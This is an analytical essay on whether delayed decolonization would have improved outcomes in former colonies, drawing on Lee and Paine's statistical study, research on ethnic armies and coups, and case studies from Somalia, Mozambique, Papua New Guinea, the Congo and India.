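If new states struggled because their colonizers left too soon, conditions should have got worse after independence. Lee and Paine tested this in a 2017 working paper by comparing each territory before and after independence. The final version is *What were the consequences of decolonization?* (Lee and Paine 2019). The study covers 1941 to 1989 and includes colonies of Western European powers that became independent between 1945 and 1989. A territory's coastline, old kingdoms and date of conquest stay the same over those years, so they cannot bias the comparison. Lee and Paine also allowed for changes that affected every territory in a given year.

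### Before and after independence

The average polyarchy score nearly doubled in the last five years of colonial rule, from 0.151 to 0.295 at independence. Over the next ten years it slipped to 0.276, losing only about an eighth of that gain. The average combines collapses such as Uganda's with successes such as Jamaica's, and even at its highest it was far below the 0.5 that V-Dem requires of a democracy.

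Most of the rise came during colonial autonomy, when local leaders ran internal affairs. In Lee and Paine's model, each year of autonomy adds about 0.031 to a colony's score, and about nine tenths of any gain carries over into the following year. Their estimates therefore imply a gain that builds up, but more slowly each year:

gain after n years of autonomy = 0.33 × (1 − 0.907ⁿ)

Three years of autonomy, as Ghana had, would raise the score by about 0.08, and ten years would raise it by about 0.21. This is the best statistical argument for a slower withdrawal, but it applies only if the colony is autonomous during the extra years. Few colonies had ten years of autonomy, so the larger figure is mostly a projection.

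The length of colonial rule before autonomy made almost no difference to the yearly gain, which was 0.032 for a colony with 64 years of foreign rule and 0.031 for one with 144. If long rule had made people readier for self-government, the colonies ruled longer should have gained more once they had some autonomy. They may have started from a higher level, however, which comparing each territory with itself would not show.

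Civil war, government revenue and income per person showed no systematic break at independence. On average, independence brought neither the chaos that many colonial officials had expected nor the repair of colonial damage that many nationalists had expected. Lee and Paine conclude that changing the rulers did little to change the underlying state or economy.

The result for civil war is the least certain because wars are rare. In the simplest version of Lee and Paine's analysis, independence reduced the odds of a new war by about 30 percent, but the conventional margin of error runs from an 80 percent reduction to odds two and a half times as high. Independence could therefore have made war much more likely without the analysis detecting it.

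New wars also became more common in the decade before independence, so delaying independence would not simply have prolonged a period of calm. In Angola, Mozambique, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, the fighting after independence largely continued the struggle against colonial or settler rule. Counting wars only from independence would wrongly attribute these conflicts to self-government.

Colonial governments had kept better order earlier in the century. Lee and Paine describe 1914 to 1945 as remarkably peaceful inside the Western European empires, with no internal wars in Africa. Their count must exclude the Rif War of the 1920s, when Spain and France sent huge armies against a Berber republic in northern Morocco. Still, large revolts were less common then than in the 1950s, when rebels could more easily get weapons and foreign support.

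### Thirteen French colonies

Colonizers may have left their best-prepared colonies first, which would make early independence look better than it was. They may also have left first where unrest was worst, which would make it look worse. To reduce this problem, Lee and Paine looked separately at 13 French colonies in sub-Saharan Africa that all became independent in 1960. France let them go because the Algerian war had disrupted French politics, not because it had judged Senegal, Niger and the others ready at the same time.

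Only 11 of the 13 had voted in 1958 to stay in the French empire, though Lee and Paine write that all of them had. Cameroon and Togo were UN trust territories and took no part in that referendum. Their dates of independence depended more on local politics and the UN, so they fit the test less well than the others.

In these colonies too, democracy rose during autonomy. After independence it fell slightly behind its earlier trend, by about 0.017 a year, as expected since many of the colonies became one-party states. But government revenue rose, which would be surprising if the states were falling apart. Lee and Paine could compare these years only with a straight-line trend, so other events of the 1960s may have affected both results.

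They also tested 16 smaller colonies whose independence, they argue, mostly followed events in a larger neighbour. For example, France gave up Morocco and Tunisia in 1956 while fighting to keep Algeria. Democracy again rose during autonomy, and independence made no clear difference to anything they measured. Some of the 16 are questionable choices. They count Malawi and Zambia as minor neighbours of Zimbabwe, but protests there did much to break up the federation that joined all three.

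These tests help show what happened when colonizers left for reasons of their own. They are less useful for judging the effect of delay, because France left all 13 colonies in the same year. Estimating the effect of another ten years of French rule would require a similar group of colonies that France kept until 1970.

### Armies recruited by ethnicity

Independence removed a protection against mutiny that averages for war and revenue do not capture. A colonial governor could call on troops from Europe if his own soldiers rebelled, but a new president usually depended on an army that a foreign government had recruited for its own purposes.

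The British and French often recruited soldiers from minorities to counterbalance historically stronger groups, according to the Africa Center, a research institute within the US Department of Defense. In Ghana, Nigeria and Togo, they recruited heavily from northern peoples. After independence, soldiers from such minorities carried out many of the first coups. The center's examples are Eyadéma in Togo, Sangoulé Lamizana in Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic and Idi Amin in Uganda. Bokassa fits poorly, since the president he overthrew was a cousin from the same ethnic group.

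In *The ethnic army and the state* (Harkness 2016), the political scientist Kristen Harkness argues that the danger of a coup comes when a leader tries to change who controls the army. A new president who doubts the loyalty of inherited officers starts promoting men from his own group. The other officers see that they will soon lose their posts, so they stage a coup while they still have their weapons. A later president who tries to dismantle an ethnic army takes the same risk. Harkness supports this with case studies and statistics on African armies. Earlier cross-country studies had found little consistent link between ethnicity and coups, perhaps because they measured how diverse a country was instead of what its leaders did to the army.

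Harkness's book *When Soldiers Rebel* opens with Uganda. After Obote suspended the constitution in 1966, he purged Baganda soldiers from the army and replaced them with fellow northerners. After attempts on his life in 1969 and 1970, he narrowed the officer corps further to his own Langi and the allied Acholi. Amin belonged to neither group and had been recruiting his own followers. He seized power in 1971 and later said he had learned of a plan to disarm everyone outside those two groups, though this may have been an excuse. Once in power, he massacred Acholi and Langi troops and faced at least seven coup attempts himself.

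In Kenya, the same practice did not lead to a successful coup. Jomo Kenyatta, the first president, created an air force and paramilitary units from his own Kikuyu community to balance an army in which the British had favoured the Kamba. The only coup attempt Harkness records came in 1982, when Daniel arap Moi, the next president, was replacing Kenyatta's appointees. Harkness writes that Kenyatta rebuilt the army's officer corps almost entirely from Kikuyus. This seems overstated, because Jackson Mulinge, a Kamba whom the British had commissioned, led the army from 1971. Kenyatta may have avoided a coup partly by keeping officers like Mulinge in command.

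If Harkness is right, another decade of colonial rule would have helped only if the colonizer had used it to recruit a more balanced army. More years of the same recruitment would have left new presidents with the same fears.

### The late promotion of African officers

Colonial governments were even slower to replace European officers than European civil servants. In 1954, a report on the King's African Rifles, the colonial army of Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika, concluded that East Africans were not yet advanced enough to be officers. Two years later the army created a new senior rank for Africans, the *effendi*, just below commissioned officer. Only African soldiers had to salute an effendi.

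The first twelve African officers in the three colonies received their commissions in July 1961. The plan then was to have 28 by the end of 1963. In September 1961, less than three months before Tanganyika's independence, the commanding general proposed 70 by mid-1962. He wanted African officers to train in Britain partly so that the new governments would not turn to communist countries.

Officers promoted so quickly had little experience of command. Amin, a former effendi, became a lieutenant in 1961 and was running Uganda's army by 1966. In January 1964, soldiers in all three countries mutinied, mainly over pay and the British officers who remained. The new governments had to ask Britain for troops to restore order.

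But the countries with the most local officers at independence did not have the most obedient armies.

| Country | Local officers at independence | What the army did |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan (1956) | The whole officer corps | Seized power in 1958 |
| Ghana (1957) | 28 | Seized power in 1966 |
| Congo (1960) | None | Mutinied within a week, seized power in 1965 |
| Nigeria (1960) | 61 | Seized power in January and July 1966 |
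| Kenya (1963) | 80 of 165 | Mutinied briefly in 1964, failed coup in 1982 |

The Congo is strong evidence that promoting African soldiers late could be disastrous. Five days after independence, Congolese soldiers rebelled against their Belgian officers after the army's commander told the troops that nothing would change. Belgium sent troops without the new government's consent, and the province of Katanga seceded. Joseph Mobutu, a former sergeant-major, became chief of staff within weeks.

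Sudan is equally strong evidence that early promotion was not enough. Murray notes in *Militarism in Africa* that it was the only sub-Saharan colony whose officers were all local at independence, because Britain had given the Sudanese army an important role in its wider strategy. Yet Welch, a political scientist who studied African armies, identifies Sudan's 1958 coup as the first major intervention by African officers. Experience may help officers overthrow a government as well as run an army.

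Nigeria's first African officer received his commission in 1948, thirteen years before Kenya's. Nigeria therefore had longer military preparation, but it also had an earlier coup. Kenya was fortunate in other ways, including having a president who did not suddenly threaten the officers he had inherited. With so few countries to compare, it is hard to conclude more than that having no local officers was dangerous.

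Training senior officers takes a long time, which is a fair argument for early preparation. A cadet who joins at 20 will normally be about 40 before he commands a large force. To give Kenya experienced generals at independence in 1963, Britain would have had to start training them around 1943, when it already ruled the country, but this would not have required delaying independence until 1983.

### Coups up to 2026

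Coups also happen in states that have long been independent. Bolivia and Argentina became independent in the early nineteenth century, and soldiers were still overthrowing their governments in the 1970s. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) counts more than 490 coups worldwide since 1950, including failed ones. *Political Fragility* (Aya and Tucker, 2026) counts 308 between 1970 and 2023, of which 148 succeeded.

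Africa has had a new series of coups since 2020. By the end of 2025, soldiers had taken power in at least nine countries: Mali, Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, gives the total as 11 but lists only these nine. A coup attempt in Benin in December 2025 failed after Nigeria's air force and regional troops intervened.

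Seven of the nine countries are former French colonies, but the date of independence cannot explain the pattern. Lee and Paine's 13 colonies all became independent in the same year, yet five have had a successful coup since 2020 and eight have not. Senegal has never had a successful coup. Its neighbour Guinea-Bissau, which became independent from Portugal 14 years later, has had several, most recently in November 2025.

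Niger is an example of how little the pace of colonial withdrawal may matter to a coup today. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought for several hours in the capital, Niamey, apparently trying to overthrow the general who had seized power in 2023. The political scientist Salah Ben Hammou traces the attempt to a losing war against jihadist groups (*Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, allAfrica, 2026). The general had justified his own coup by saying the elected government had failed to stop these groups, but their attacks got worse, and junior officers and frontline soldiers suffered most of the losses. France had left 66 years earlier, so probably none of the men fighting in Niamey had served under it.

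Colonial recruitment methods may have had a longer influence than the date of withdrawal. allAfrica's *Military Coups Promise Change* (2026), by the economist and legal scholar John Mukum Mbaku, names Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria as countries where leaders have filled senior military posts from their own ethnic groups. But Ethiopia was never a colony in the usual sense, so leaders can do this without a colonial example.

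### What independence itself may teach

People may also learn to govern themselves after independence, though supporters of longer preparation often assume they learn before it. *Length of Independence and the State-Democracy Nexus*, by Denk and Carsten Anckar (not Dag Anckar, who counted Britain's former territories), starts from the finding that democracies are less likely to break down the longer their countries have been independent. The pattern holds whenever the countries became independent. Years of democratic government also seem to make democracy more secure, but only in states created after 1946.

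Denk and Anckar's proposed explanation is that states become more capable as they get older. A government that can collect taxes, keep order and enforce court decisions gives its opponents less reason to abandon elections in a crisis. They set out to use V-Dem's data to test this explanation and whether greater capacity helps dictatorships become democratic.

The weakest democracies may fail first, which would produce a similar pattern even if no one learned anything. Suppose 50 fragile democracies each have a 10 percent chance of failing every year, and 50 sturdy ones have a 1 percent chance. The overall failure rate would be 5.5 percent in the first year. After twenty years, about 6 fragile and 41 sturdy democracies would remain, and the rate would fall to about 2.2 percent, though no country's chance of failing had changed.

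This objection applies less directly to years of independence than to years of democracy. Ghana's present democracy began in 1992, 35 years after independence, so that democracy did not have to survive those years for Ghana to be included. Yet countries that restored democracy in the 1990s also benefited from the end of the Cold War and from foreign pressure for elections, so time since independence may partly reflect how the world had changed.

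If countries learn to govern themselves by being independent, delaying independence also delays that learning, which supporters of longer colonial rule usually leave out. Moving a country's independence from 1960 to 1970 means that by 1990 it has had ten more years of colonial rule but ten fewer years of governing itself. The delay is justified only if the added colonial years were more useful than the independent years they replaced.

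### Italian Somaliland

Italian Somaliland is a good example of a planned withdrawal because the UN set a deadline for it. Italy had lost the colony during the Second World War, and in 1949 the General Assembly decided that Italy should return as trustee for ten years, after which the territory would become independent. Italy could not extend its rule by declaring the Somalis unready. Representatives of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines formed a council in Mogadishu to advise the Italians.

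The Italians prepared the territory quickly. They opened a school of politics and administration in 1950, held municipal elections in 1954 and let voters elect most of a legislature in 1956. By then, Somalis ran the districts and provinces. The territory became independent on 1 July 1960, a few months ahead of schedule, and united the same day with British Somaliland, which had been independent for five days.

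Italy's trusteeship in Somalia seemed at first to have worked. In 1967, the Somali parliament voted out the sitting president, Aden Abdullah Osman, and he left office peacefully, which was almost unheard of in Africa at the time. But more than 60 parties, many of them based on clans, contested the election of March 1969, and nearly all the opposition members then joined the governing party, hoping for posts and money. A policeman assassinated the new president that October. Six days later the army seized power under Mohamed Siad Barre, who had attended an Italian police academy during the trusteeship.

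Somalia's democracy lasted nine years, longer than many African democracies of the 1960s, so the trusteeship may have helped, but it did not prepare Somalia for the military threat it faced after 1960. The government claimed Somali-inhabited parts of Ethiopia and Kenya, fought Ethiopia in 1964 and used Soviet aid to build a large army. A longer trusteeship would not have changed the borders, and a smaller army might have protected democracy more than further elections would have.

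British Somaliland had much less preparation. It first elected most of its legislature in February 1960, four months before independence. The territory broke away as Somaliland when Barre's government collapsed in 1991, and most governments do not recognize it as a state. Yet it has since had the better democratic record, and its voters removed sitting presidents in 2010 and 2024. Clan elders negotiated its political settlement at a series of conferences in the early 1990s, so its recovery is better evidence of what people can build after a collapse than of the effects of any colonial policy.

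The Philippines had a similar ten-year timetable but a much longer history of elections. In 1934 the US Congress passed a law granting independence after a decade of self-government, and the United States kept to that schedule in 1946 despite the Japanese occupation. Filipinos had elected a national assembly since 1907. After independence they voted out three sitting presidents before Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in 1972. Their democracy lasted almost three times as long as Somalia's, as one would expect if the years of voting mattered more than the timetable.

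### Portuguese Africa and Papua New Guinea

Portugal stayed in Africa for about fifteen years after France and Belgium had given up most of their colonies there. In that time it greatly expanded primary schooling and, in 1961, abolished the legal status that had denied most Africans citizenship and exposed them to forced labour. It also encouraged more white settlers to come, and Angola's white population rose from roughly 170,000 in 1960 to more than 300,000 by the end of Portuguese rule.

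These reforms did not include free elections, and they took place during wars that began in Angola in 1961, Guinea-Bissau in 1963 and Mozambique in 1964. The delay ended only when Portuguese officers, tired of the fighting, overthrew their own government in April 1974. Mozambique became independent in June 1975 under Frelimo, the movement that had fought the Portuguese, with no election beforehand. Most of the settlers left, including many of the country's skilled workers. Lee and Paine count eight such handovers worldwide and describe them as military surrenders more than constitutional transfers.

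Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, killed perhaps a million people, many through famine. The delay in independence was not the only cause, since Rhodesia and then South Africa armed the rebels. Comparing Portugal's five African colonies suggests that fighting a war for independence did more harm than gaining it late. Cape Verde and São Tomé and Príncipe became independent just as late without a war on their own soil, and both have been democracies since 1991, apart from two brief coups in São Tomé.

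Papua New Guinea also became independent in 1975, but from a democracy, Australia, and without a war. Australian officials had long assumed that self-government was decades away. In 1962, a UN mission under Hugh Foot called for an elected parliament of about 100 members. Australia held the first general election in 1964, by universal suffrage, but for a smaller chamber than the mission had proposed. Two more elections followed in 1968 and 1972, internal self-government in 1973, and full independence less than two years later.

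Papua New Guinea had 11 years of general elections before independence, fewer than the 15 that usually went with lasting democracy in Lee and Paine's book, so by that standard the withdrawal was fast. Yet the country has held national elections every five years since 1977 and has never had a successful coup. The political scientist Benjamin Reilly has argued that its extreme diversity helps, because no ethnic group is big enough to control the state. By the same reasoning, no leader could easily fill the army with members of his own group, and the army is also small.

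The country has been less successful at keeping order. Violence and fraud have damaged many of its elections, and a separatist war on the island of Bougainville killed thousands of people between 1988 and 1998. The war grew out of a dispute over a copper mine that opened under Australian rule, and Bougainville's leaders had declared the island independent two weeks before Papua New Guinea became independent. Longer Australian rule would have prevented the war only if it had settled the dispute, which Australia had helped to create.

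Papua New Guinea also differs from most colonies because many of its people wanted to wait. Politicians from the highlands, where schools and government had arrived late, feared that better-educated people from the coast would dominate an independent state. The party that opposed early self-government won the most seats in 1972, but Michael Somare formed a coalition that supported early self-government. A delay chosen by voters would have been easier to justify than one imposed from outside, and much less likely to provoke a revolt.

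### Total years and one more year

Even if longer colonial rule led to better outcomes, it would not follow that any colony should have waited longer for independence. Olsson compares colonies by total years of rule, whereas a colonial government in 1960 had to decide whether to stay one more year, or ten. His late colonies differ mainly in when Europeans conquered them, so they provide very little evidence about the effects of leaving at different times. An extra decade of rule in the 1880s, when officials were mapping the interior, might have had quite different effects from an extra decade in the 1960s, when people were demanding the vote.

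Total years of colonial rule are also misleading if preparation starts only when the end is near. If a colonial government always introduces elections eight years before it leaves, a colony gets eight years of elections whether it becomes independent in 1960 or 1970. The later date adds ten years of foreign rule but no preparation. Waiting would help only if the government had already begun serious reforms and continued them through the extra decade.

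A slower withdrawal would probably have helped little in East Africa, because the army there, like Kenya's civil service, began to train Africans seriously for senior posts only when independence was near. Lee and Paine's figures fit this pattern, since democracy rose sharply in the years of autonomy, when independence was usually already planned.

Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, is an exception. Britain introduced universal suffrage there in 1931 without setting a date for leaving, and elected ministers ran much of the government for most of the next 17 years. After independence in 1948, voters replaced the governing party several times, and a coup attempt in 1962 failed. Colonial rule could therefore include a long period of real self-government, which seems to have helped democracy. It did not prevent the civil war between the government and Tamil separatists from 1983 to 2009.

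The Congo is the strongest case for a slower withdrawal. In 1955 a Belgian academic, Jef van Bilsen, proposed a thirty-year plan for its independence, and many Belgians thought him recklessly impatient. After riots in the capital in January 1959, the Belgian government lost confidence, and a year later it agreed to leave within five months. Thirty years of determined training would surely have left more Congolese officers, doctors and administrators. But by 1960 Belgium no longer had the option of 25 peaceful years of training. Few Belgians wanted to fight a war like Algeria's to gain that time, and Belgium had wasted the earlier decades, when it could have trained people peacefully.

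In *Decolonization* (2017), Jansen and Osterhammel write that Europeans imagined they would control the withdrawal and end it on friendly terms with grateful new states, but conclude that only a few cases came close. The risk of war varied between colonies. Lee and Paine point out that nearly every major war of decolonization after 1945 took place in a colony that had a sizeable settler minority or that an enemy had occupied during the Second World War. A small island with neither could probably have waited for independence with much less risk of war than Kenya or Indonesia.

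India in 1947 is a rare case where the dispute is over less than a year. In February Britain announced that it would leave by June 1948, but in June the last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, brought the date forward to 15 August 1947. The British lawyer who drew the new borders had about five weeks, and the government published them two days after independence. Estimates of the deaths in the violence of partition range from about 200,000 to 2 million. Ten more months would have allowed time to publish the borders before independence and place troops along them. However, thousands had already died under British rule in Calcutta in 1946 and in Punjab in March 1947, and the British feared that they were losing control of both the police and the army. A later date might have saved many lives or given armed groups longer to prepare.

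The government that judged whether a colony needed more time also had its own reasons to stay or go. By staying, it kept its military bases, its control over trade and its settlers' property. If independence had to wait until a colony was ready, the government could also prolong its rule by doing little to prepare its subjects. That is a good reason to distrust a ruler's claim that a people is not ready, and it helps explain why the UN declared in Resolution 1514 that a lack of preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence.

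The same conflict of interest could also lead a colonizer to leave too soon. In 1957 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, asked officials for a "profit and loss account" of each colony. Once a colony cost more than it was worth, its ruler had a reason to declare it ready for independence, whatever the state of its schools or army. The UN's deadline for Italian Somaliland prevented Italy from extending its rule indefinitely, but it also left Somalis no way to ask for more time. Highlanders in Papua New Guinea were able to argue for a later independence date in an elected parliament, although they lost.
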